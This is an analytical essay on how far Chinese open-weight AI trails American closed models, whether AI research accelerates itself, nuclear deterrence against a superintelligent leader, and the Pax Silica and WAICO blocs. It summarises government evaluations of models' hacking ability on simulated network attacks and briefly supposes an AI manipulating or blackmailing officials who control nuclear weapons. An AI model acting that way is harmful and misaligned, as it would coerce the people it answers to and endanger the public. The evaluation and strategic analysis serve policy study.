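Most public measurements compare closed models, which developers run on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are mostly American and the best open ones mostly Chinese, so the comparison is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries in AI. It is inexact because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and laboratories in both countries have models they haven't released.

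Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In May 2026, it found that the best open models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb describes how to calculate such a lag using a different index. The lag is the time between an open model's release and the earliest date on which a closed model had scored as high. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched a closed model that was 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on that index, while the best closed model by then scored 60.

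A lag of this kind measures how long ago the leader was where its rival is now. The lead, or the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current level, can be longer. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to 8 ECI points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's scores for the best open models rose 9.4 points in the 11 months from DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 update to Kimi K2.6. At that pace, open models would need about nine months to gain another 8 points. The scores are uncertain by several points, but the lead could well be twice as long as the lag.

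Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may not get the best performance from them.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI estimates the overall gap at four to seven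 months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The gap may since have stopped shrinking. AISI matched the Chinese models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier, and two closed models released in April showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later set a record for open models but still trailed the American leaders by a wide margin in a joint British and American test, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber tasks at six to seven months.

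American officials claim a longer lead. President Trump said in September that the United States was ahead "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was explaining why he did not want to share American AI with China, and he cited no measurement.

| Source | Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
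| AISI, 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, more for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| President Trump, September 2026 | None given | 12 to 18 months |

A one-year lead is plausible if the lead is longer than the lag and American laboratories have better unreleased models. No public test supports the two-year lead that Trump said some people estimate.

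The follower's models are also cheaper to use. At advertised rates, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A country that is behind could afford many more attempts at tasks that the weaker model can do at all.

### Six months at two speeds

The best American models gained about 12 ECI points between April 2025 and April 2026. At that rate, a six-month lead equals 6 points. If the leader had GPT-5.5 Pro, the most capable model of April 2026 by Epoch AI's scores, its rival would have something like Gemini 3 Pro, from the previous November. If progress were three times as fast, a six-month lead would be 18 points, and the rival would have something like o3-mini, from January 2025.

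Now suppose AI causes the change of speed. Each side progresses three times as fast once its models reach a certain level, and the leader gets there six months before its rival. In those six months, the leader gains 18 points and the rival gains 6, so the capability gap grows from 6 points to 18. Then the rival speeds up too and needs six months to gain 18 points, so the lead is still six months.

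*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that once AI has automated most AI research, the leader's advantage "can only grow". In the example, the rival never falls further behind in time, because it has the same resources and follows the same path. For the lead in time to grow, the leader needs another advantage, such as more chips, or must use the temporary gap to hold the rival back. The capability gap will keep widening only if each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner.

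### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and eight co-authors examine this condition in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They call it self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if developers add no more researchers or compute. Automating all AI research would not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

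Their condition is roughly

$$r \times e \times 6.5 > 1.$$

Here $r$ is the percentage by which AI algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1 percent, and $e$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. The number 6.5, from Epoch AI's work on compute and capability, means that a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. If $r$ is about 1, acceleration sustains itself when $e$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, the threshold Cunningham and colleagues report.

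They estimate that $e$ has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared, which is too low to meet the condition, though it seems to be rising. With $r$ at 1, the left side of the condition is about 0.6. At that value, two developers with equal and fixed resources would slowly converge in their model, because the one behind makes proportionally faster progress. If the left side were above 1, the leader would pull away.

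Even below the threshold, the feedback makes extra resources more valuable. If a developer adds compute or researchers, better AI adds to their effect on research, and the eventual gain in efficiency is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.59} \approx 2.4.$$

An American advantage in chips could therefore produce a larger advantage in algorithms, without any explosion.

The estimate of 9 percent relies on what engineers and developers say about themselves, and their reports vary widely. To compare them, suppose that each reported gain came from a rise of 15 ECI points, about as much as the best models improved between February 2025 and March 2026:

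| Self-reported gain | Size | Gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in METR's survey of technical workers | 1.4 to 2 times | 2 to 5% |
| Productivity in Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times | 10% |
| Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times | 15% |

The survey suggests that the threshold is far away, while counts of lines of code suggest that AI has almost reached it. Those counts are the weakest evidence, since AI can write more code than a project needs. Even if engineers do work faster, research may speed up much less if they then have to wait for experiments to finish. On tests of AI research, models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

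Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities from broad ones. AI could become extremely good at making AI training more efficient without improving nearly as much at designing a missile or running a factory. The leader's scores on research tests could then rise very quickly while its army gained little.

### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even a leader with superintelligence could not conquer a well-prepared nuclear power.

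Fearon starts from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's point that nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy its enemy's cities without defeating its army first. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

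To escape this, the leader would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. In a simple model, the rival has $N$ weapons and the attacker destroys each with independent probability $p$, so the chance that none survives is $p^N$. If the rival has 200 weapons, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each has only a 13 percent chance of destroying them all. Raising the chance for each weapon to 99.9 percent raises the chance of complete success to 82 percent. To be 99 percent sure of complete success, the attacker would need a 99.995 percent chance of destroying each weapon. The rival can make this even harder by using decoys or moving its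 submarines into large lakes where enemy ships cannot follow.

A defence would have to stop large numbers of missiles that change course unpredictably, and missiles are not the only way to deliver a bomb. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. A desperate state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's territory in advance.

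The leader also could not test its first strike or its defence under real conditions. An AI could run simulations, but these would rest on assumptions that nobody could check, so the leader would have to risk its own cities on the results.

Leopold Aschenbrenner takes the opposite view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of "Situational Awareness". He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to make decades of military progress very quickly and give their owner complete dominance. This challenges Fearon's assumption that the rival will have time to respond, since building decoys and redesigning submarines can take years. Fearon's answer is that the leader also needs time to manufacture its inventions, train people to use them and integrate them into its military organisations. The outcome then depends on whether the leader can build its new weapons, perhaps secretly, before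 the rival adapts.

Another objection is that weapons may not fail independently. A single flaw in the command system could disable hundreds of them at once, and the calculation above would no longer apply. Fearon replies that states can isolate these systems further from outside networks and use printed codes. The outage would also be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. But he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge, except that such an AI would create even worse problems.

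A leader's attempt at superiority could also cause a war the leader never intended. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis. A state falling behind might let machines decide when to launch, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon agrees that mutual fear in a crisis is more dangerous than a planned first strike.

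Fearon's argument is persuasive for a lead of months, because a first strike has to work almost perfectly and the attacker can't practise it. It is weaker if the leader's technology advances by decades while its rival's stays the same. Nuclear deterrence also doesn't directly protect the many countries without nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that better AI could help a state seize disputed territory that its nuclear opponent does not consider vital.

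### Could one country outgrow the others without a war?

A leader might not need to attack anyone. In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson asks whether it could simply grow until all other economies were negligible. AI and robots would allow an economy to turn output into more workers, so he uses the model described earlier, in which the growth rate is proportional to output $Y$:

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t},$$

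where $Y_0$ is output at the start and $k$ sets the speed. Suppose a bloc begins with 55 percent of world output and neither trades with the other countries nor lets them copy its technology:

| Bloc's output | Output of all other countries | Bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | 45 | 55% |
| 550 | 171 | 76% |
| 5,500 | 237 | 96% |

The other countries become five times as rich but still end up with almost none of the world's output. For this to happen, the bloc's output must first grow a hundredfold, and the bloc must keep its technology to itself throughout.

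Davidson thinks the United States could raise its share of world output from a quarter to more than half by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would give the United States about 70 percent. (He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, since a share can't rise from 25 to 200 percent.) Britain is a mixed precedent, though, because other countries later industrialised and overtook it.

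No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson considers a case in which everyone's output falls to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, and the leader might accept the loss to gain permanent dominance. It could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get better terms of trade. This assumes the leader can replace what it used to import. For chips, the American-led bloc would have to include the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea.

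Davidson himself finds it the most convincing objection that those behind could copy the leader's technology. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power in a coup might manage to block the sales that spread technology, because obedient AI systems could run both the government and the economy for them. An alliance united by ideology is more likely to block those sales.

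Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. Suppose it had the only frontier AI for a while and had acquired \$1 trillion of factories and robots. To overtake the rest of the world's roughly \$400 trillion of physical capital within nine months, it would have to double its capital every month. Davidson expects a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than \$2 trillion after nine months. He later added that a burst of software progress beforehand would make the scenario more plausible, but a government would have strong reasons to stop the company.

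Even a country with 96 percent of world output would not automatically have a decisive strategic advantage. If Fearon is right, it could not safely invade a nuclear power or force one to give up anything vital. But it could set the terms of trade for everyone else and use most of the world's factories to look for a way around nuclear deterrence.

The leading country could also use its lead to claim resources that nobody owns. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the solar system's energy would have an enormous and permanent advantage. Davidson expects that without such resources, the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology and the others would catch up. It is unclear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take much more than 60 percent of the resources in space, particularly if its rivals understood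 what was at stake.

### Theft, copying and catching up

Besides sabotaging the leader, rivals can close a gap by stealing a model's weights, training their own models on its answers, or working out its methods from what the developer publishes. According to Davidson, OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier to build when it announced the model with a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computation. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to replicate GPT-4. DeepSeek released the first really capable open reasoning model only four months after a preview of o1, though it did not fully catch up.

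Theft is the fastest way to catch up, but it doesn't give the rival more chips. Suppose a rival with a fifth of the leader's compute steals the leader's best model, erasing a six-month lead. If progress is proportional to compute, the rival falls behind by 0.8 months every month, and the leader regains its six-month lead after seven and a half months. If progress is proportional to the square root of compute, that takes about 11 months. A rival might need to steal only once if it had as much compute as the leader, but with little compute it would have to keep stealing.

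The leader could try to close these routes. The online commenter on Forethought's article, who thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else, argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human will know the important secrets, so foreign spies will have nobody to recruit. Keeping AI systems from leaking would be easier than silencing a whole industry, and more capable AI would be better at stopping cyberattacks. Such secrecy is plausible for research methods but less so for anything the leader sells, because customers can study a robot or a chip and train their own models on a commercial model's answers.

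The leader therefore has to choose between secrecy and sales. If it keeps its best models to itself, it loses revenue and the influence that comes from supplying other countries, and its rivals may supply those countries instead. It could sell weaker models and keep the best for research and the armed forces. This would slow copying, but it would also give up some of the economic growth that Davidson's argument needs.

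### What would change a reasonable reader's mind

Developers could provide the most useful evidence soon. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Better evidence on military and economic superiority will probably take longer.

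| Question | Evidence for lasting dominance | Evidence for catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI research accelerate itself? | Each ECI point raises research output by well over 15% for several generations of models | The figure stays near 9%, or falls because experiments need more compute |
| Does the lead grow? | Rivals fall further behind in months on private tests | The lag stays at four to seven months even as progress speeds up |
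| Can the leader prevent copying? | Rivals cannot match models that the leader has kept private for a year | They match them within months |
| Can AI defeat nuclear deterrence? | Military exercises in which AI repeatedly finds many submarines at once, despite decoys | Cheap decoys and new delivery methods keep working |
| Can one country or bloc outgrow the rest? | Its share of world industrial output rises quickly and it blocks exports of its best technology | Robot factories spread to countries with workers and existing plants |

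Strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration should worry someone who now expects rivals to catch up, but it would not by itself show that the leader could disarm a nuclear power. A government might keep evidence of that ability secret, since a country that had learned to find submarines would lose much of the advantage by announcing it.

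## Which bloc states and companies join in practice

Governments have to choose partners long before such evidence becomes available. They have been able to join Pax Silica, a US-led group that aims to secure supplies for AI, since December 2025, and the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) since July 2026.

### What the theories predict

The United States has by far the most compute, so states that balance against the strongest actor should join China's organisation. The earlier example with actors A, B and C gives the same prediction, because C does better with the weaker partner. States that bandwagon, or side with the strongest, should join Pax Silica. Hedgers should join both, or join one and keep dealing with the other, as long as neither leader makes them choose.

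The predictions are hard to test because governments may balance against the country they fear most even if another country is stronger. Japan would sign the same document to join the United States out of fear of China, which is balancing, as Norway would to join because it expects good business, which is bandwagoning. The difference should appear only when membership brings losses, which a frightened state will accept to weaken the country it fears but a state looking for profit will not.

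### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025. The group covers minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the American think tank ITIF. Pax Silica is partly a way to win customers, as well as to secure supplies. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who designed it, said in remarks published by the Hudson Institute that the United States also had to build the best technology and make American-led systems "the global default".

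The State Department seems to have picked the early members for what they could supply. The table draws mainly on an analysis by the Atlantic Council, another think tank.

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials |
| South Korea | Memory and chip manufacturing |
| Australia | Critical minerals |
| Israel and the United Kingdom | Specialised chip design |
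| India | Engineers and some mineral processing |
| Singapore | Data connections and a regional base for American companies |
| United Arab Emirates and Qatar | Energy and state investment funds |
| Sweden | Equipment for 5G networks |
| Norway | The world's largest sovereign wealth fund, and minerals |

Published membership counts differ, mostly because they refer to different dates or documents. ITIF lists seven signatories at the launch: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Atlantic Council's figure of eleven probably includes Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, India and Sweden, which signed between January and March 2026. In May, *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group* (Banjo, 2026) called Norway the 15th country to join. Norway was the 14th to sign; the count of 15 includes the Netherlands, which was then taking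 part without having signed.

Helberg announced nine more signatories at a summit in Washington on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The State Department's list, described in MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), had ten. Those ten and Italy, which signed at the end of July, bring the total to 25, which matches ITIF's figure for August. Some counts leave out the European Union, which signed separately from its member states. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, gave a total of 26 in late November, which would mean one new signatory since the summer.

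The often-quoted figure of 35 refers to a separate statement on AI from the June summit, whose signatories favor policies that promote growth over strict regulation. Countries could sign it without joining Pax Silica. Estonia signed the statement but became only an observer in Pax Silica (Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Tsahkna*, 2026).

Signing the *Pax Silica Declaration* commits a country to very little. The text contains no deadlines, sums of money or penalties, and it doesn't mention China. It uses weak verbs like "recognize", "encourage" and "endeavor". The signatories consider it important to cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each of them with its own export controls. They also say they will try to give trusted partners access to every layer of AI technology.

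The known financial commitments are modest. At least three members have promised money through their sovereign wealth funds, and Helberg announced an investor consortium in March. The US government planned to contribute $250 million, about 2 percent of the cost of the $13 billion plant SK Hynix is building. American officials also offer members a "concierge" service to help them buy American AI products. But the Atlantic Council notes that foreign companies seem unable to take part in the export packages, which makes the offer less attractive to countries that want to sell as well as buy.

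Several governments have nonetheless given commercial reasons for joining. Norway's trade minister hoped for better access to advanced supply chains, according to the Ministry of Trade, Industry and Fisheries' *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative* (2026). Joining also raised the status of India, Singapore and the Emirates, which the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put in its second tier. They objected to the idea of staying at least a generation behind the best technology. As members of Pax Silica, they have the same formal position as Britain or Japan.

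### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, ten members (the seven founding signatories plus India, Qatar and the Emirates) signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration, whose text Tulsa Today reprints. They want to protect "sensitive technologies", which they define as those whose theft or illicit transfer would give hostile actors a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. They also agreed to protect critical infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks.

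This is more specific than the first declaration, but it still has no list of technologies and no penalties. The signatories resolved to set up working groups and proposed five, on policy, adoption, supply chains, secure hubs and security. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" refers to "artificial intelligence" for some participants, so evidently not all ten were willing to adopt the new American name without qualification.

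Who has signed the document on protecting sensitive technology matters more than its wording. South Korea has signed, which brings in two of the three leading makers of high-bandwidth memory. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, which host ASML and TSMC, the companies with the two strongest chokepoints, have not. The Netherlands had joined Pax Silica by June, but no EU country has signed this document.

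Taiwan has never been a full member. Chen, Wu and Gorin report in *US Says Pax Silica May Add New Partners in Early 2026* that it was a "guest contributor" at the launch, along with the European Union, Canada and the OECD. The EU has since signed, while Taiwan remains a non-signatory partner. A likely reason is that the United States and most other members don't formally recognise Taiwan as a state. The bloc may lose little in practice, because Taiwan depends on American protection and TSMC already follows American export rules. Taiwan, however, gets no vote on what the working groups do and no promise of help in return for its chips.

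### What members have received

The United States made no exception for Pax Silica members in its June order cutting foreign users off from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, which came in the same month as the Washington summit. British and Japanese users lost access just as Russian users would have. When The National, an Emirati newspaper, asked about this, a State Department representative answered that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies were compatible.

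The November rule on rented chips also affected Singapore and some Israeli chip designers, although both countries had signed the San Francisco Declaration that same month. Washington had security reasons for both measures, but members have no evidence so far that they will be exempt from sudden American restrictions.

The other members also don't fully trust each other. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, notes that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Both countries are now founding members of a group meant to protect its members from this kind of pressure.

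### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries, including China, founded WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai and intended to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI. The UN secretary-general attended the ceremony.

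The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Five founders are members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Myanmar). No major Western democracy joined. The number of signatories later rose to 38, according to *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* on the Russian business site Клерк.ру.

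Membership in the World AI Cooperation Organization has a firmer legal basis than membership in Pax Silica, because states sign an agreement and then approve it at home. China's legislature has ratified the agreement, according to a Foreign Ministry statement quoted in *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members* (Mchunu, 2026), and Russia's government has approved it. But the planned activities are undemanding. Members will exchange experience and technology, coordinate their national strategies, and run joint research and education projects.

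China supplies most of what the organisation has to offer. President Xi promised thousands of AI training places for developing countries, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*. Members also get a say in proposed rules and technical standards, which many of them have had no part in writing. In return, they give China diplomatic support and perhaps future customers. Apart from China, few members control anything frontier developers could not replace.

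| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declarations | An agreement that states approve at home |
| Size in November 2026 | 26 signatories | 38 signatories |
| What the leader offers | Help with buying American AI, joint investment | Training, shared technology, a say in standards |
| What members control | Lithography, memory, chip materials, capital | Minerals and their refining, mostly in China; large markets |
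| Joining the other bloc | Washington reportedly planned to forbid it | Beijing has invited a Pax Silica founder |

Pax Silica thus has the more valuable members but the weaker legal form, perhaps because its members have more to lose from binding commitments. Governments can bind themselves to exchange training courses at almost no cost, but a binding promise about lithography exports could cost them billions in sales.

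### States that keep both doors open

Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the end of June and helped found WAICO three weeks later. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* relays an August Reuters report that the United States was preparing to tell a dozen countries that signing the Chinese agreement would exclude them from Pax Silica. Yet in late November The Standard still described Kazakhstan as a member of both. Either the United States never delivered the warning or it decided that losing Kazakhstan's minerals would be worse than tolerating its double membership.

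Singapore was the first founding member of Pax Silica to publicly consider joining the other bloc. In a statement close to textbook hedging, its digital minister, Josephine Teo, told Parliament in September that the government had received an invitation to WAICO and would weigh it alongside its other ties with China. She thought one-to-one comparisons between the two groups were not very meaningful.

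A few days after signing the San Francisco Declaration, the prime ministers of Australia and Singapore both met Chinese leaders. Australia agreed to a bilateral dialogue on AI safety and governance, and Singapore's Lawrence Wong spoke of practical cooperation in healthcare and manufacturing. An editorial in The Standard reports these events and takes them as a sign of the limits of Washington's bloc.

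That reading is too strong for Australia, because the United States has arranged a very similar dialogue with China, and Australia is not deserting its ally by doing the same. Singapore went a little further, since AI in hospitals and factories creates the kind of lasting dependence that Helberg wants countries to have on American systems. But neither of the declarations Singapore signed forbids it.

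Some founders of WAICO, the Chinese organisation, also hedge. Brazil helped found it while the Brazilian legislature worked on an AI law modelled on the European Union's, and the country still seeks Western technology and investment. Malaysia hosts many of the data centres where Chinese companies rent American chips, and it would lose a great deal if joining WAICO meant giving up those chips.

Europe is hedging against both the United States and China. On 3 December, the French president and the Dutch prime minister announced a coalition of eight companies, including ASML, Airbus, Siemens and Mistral, that plans joint chip design centres and computing capacity. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said both superpowers had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).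 The Commission had signed the Pax Silica Declaration in June. Another 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion in total. The hedge is still small, since Anthropic alone owes suppliers more than twenty times that amount over the next year.

### What would count as a costly test

A signature that costs nothing says little about a country's intentions, because a loyal ally and a hedger would both sign. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a country is firmly aligned with the United States or merely hedging. All aligned countries would sign a non-binding declaration, and so would 90 percent of hedgers. After the country signs, the probability that it is aligned is

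$$\frac{0.5\times 1}{0.5\times 1+0.5\times 0.9}\approx 53\%,$$

hardly more than before. Now suppose the United States asks for something expensive, which 70 percent of aligned countries would do and only 10 percent of hedgers. If the country agrees, the probability rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7+0.5\times 0.1}\approx 88\%.$$

A refusal would be less informative, because 30 percent of aligned countries would refuse as well. The probability would fall to 25 percent.

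In 2023, before Pax Silica existed, Japan and the Netherlands restricted their own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, even though doing so was expensive. This is much better evidence of alignment than a signature from 2025 or 2026, but it is imperfect because the United States put strong pressure on both countries. A country that gives way to pressure shows that it is dependent, and it may stop cooperating when the pressure ends.

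The Netherlands signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but its government is evidently still unwilling to give up more Chinese business. The MATCH Act, which Congress is adding to its annual defence bill, would further restrict ASML's sales of immersion deep-ultraviolet systems, an older type of lithography machine, to Chinese customers. It would also restrict the servicing of machines already in China. According to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), the Dutch and French governments strongly oppose these provisions.

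A government can share Washington's aim and still object when Congress makes rules for a Dutch company, so Dutch opposition doesn't mean that the country leans towards China. If the Netherlands wrote similar restrictions into its own law and accepted the lost sales, that would be strong evidence of alignment. If ASML stopped selling only because its machines contain American parts, that would show American leverage instead.

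Other members face tests too. South Korea could give members' companies priority for scarce memory even when a buyer outside the bloc offers more. Members could pay extra for minerals refined outside China for long enough to keep a new refinery in business. Washington could exempt members the next time it restricts access to a model. China could test WAICO similarly by asking Malaysia or Brazil to refuse American chips, but they would probably decline, so it has little reason to ask.

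Most members of both blocs seem to be hedging, since they have given up little by joining. But the countries that depend on American protection are almost all in Pax Silica or close to it, while WAICO consists mainly of developing countries and opponents of the United States. The prediction that actor C would join the weaker side therefore fails for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. The simplest explanation is that these countries already have security ties with the United States, which the example leaves out. However, they have also promised very little so far. In the example, C can ask for the most while it is uncommitted, and a non-binding declaration lets countries that hold chokepoints remain uncommitted.

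### Are frontier developers national assets?

Companies face a different choice from states, because a government can give orders to companies on its territory. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take charge of the leading developers in a national project. The dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration shows that frontier developers are not simply national assets, because they reliably sell only where their government allows but do not reliably build what it asks for.

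The administration pressed Anthropic to remove protections from its technology, and the company refused. President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left" and "woke" company and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic accepted the loss of government business, which makes this a costly test by the standard used above for states and better evidence of the company's independence than any statement of principles.

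Anthropic could also afford to refuse. Its $200 million Pentagon contract equalled roughly 0.3 percent of its yearly revenue by autumn 2026. A developer that depended on military orders would have found it much harder to refuse.

Anthropic did obey the June order on foreign users immediately. The administration was hostile in both cases, but refusing to alter a product risks losing one customer, while defying an export order risks prosecution and the loss of every customer abroad. A government that wants more than compliance with an export order, such as a model built to its specifications, needs either the engineers' cooperation or a law that compels it.

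Anthropic still sides with the United States, but it disagrees with the government about how to compete with China. Amodei wants the United States to stay ahead and would sell China fewer chips than Trump allows, while Nvidia has wanted to sell more than he allows. Chinese companies' interests can also differ from their government's. ByteDance and Alibaba sought Nvidia chips for data centres abroad when Beijing wanted Chinese buyers to depend less on American chips.

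ASML's commercial interests pull it towards customers in both blocs. It makes only 1 percent of its sales in Europe, and its most advanced machines go almost entirely to the United States and East Asia. Yet it has invested €1.7 billion in the French developer Mistral and is helping to build computing capacity in Europe. The Dutch and French governments defend its sales to China against Congress, so they are acting for the company at least as much as it is acting for them.

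### Promises about speed

Companies could also form their own group and agree to develop AI more slowly or more carefully. This agreement would be voluntary, so it would bind a company only as long as its managers wanted to keep it, unlike a law of the kind Amodei wants, which would bind every company in the United States.

The safety policies of the three leading American developers contain voluntary promises, and as Brundage pointed out, they allow each company to relax its safeguards if others do. Suppose each company independently has a 10 percent chance per year of relaxing its safeguards unprompted. The chance that at least one does so in a given year, which frees the others to follow, is $1-0.9^3$, or about 27 percent. With six companies it would be 47 percent. Developers outside the group weaken the promises further, because a Chinese company that has promised nothing could give the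 American ones a reason to go faster.

These exit clauses may do little damage. Restraint is also conditional in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that promised to go slowly whatever happened would invite its rivals to overtake it. The clauses could work like the restraint in the model if companies could see one another's progress and would tighten their safeguards again after relaxing them, but Brundage's remark covers only the relaxing.

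The developers' binding promises mostly favour speed. Anthropic's computing contracts are the clearest case. If Anthropic held back its next model for a long time, it would still owe the money and might have less income to pay it. The contracts don't rule out a slower pace, because Anthropic could use some of the computing for safety research or to serve customers with older models. But a company that breaks such contracts can expect its suppliers to sue, whereas one that loosens its own safety policy mainly risks criticism.
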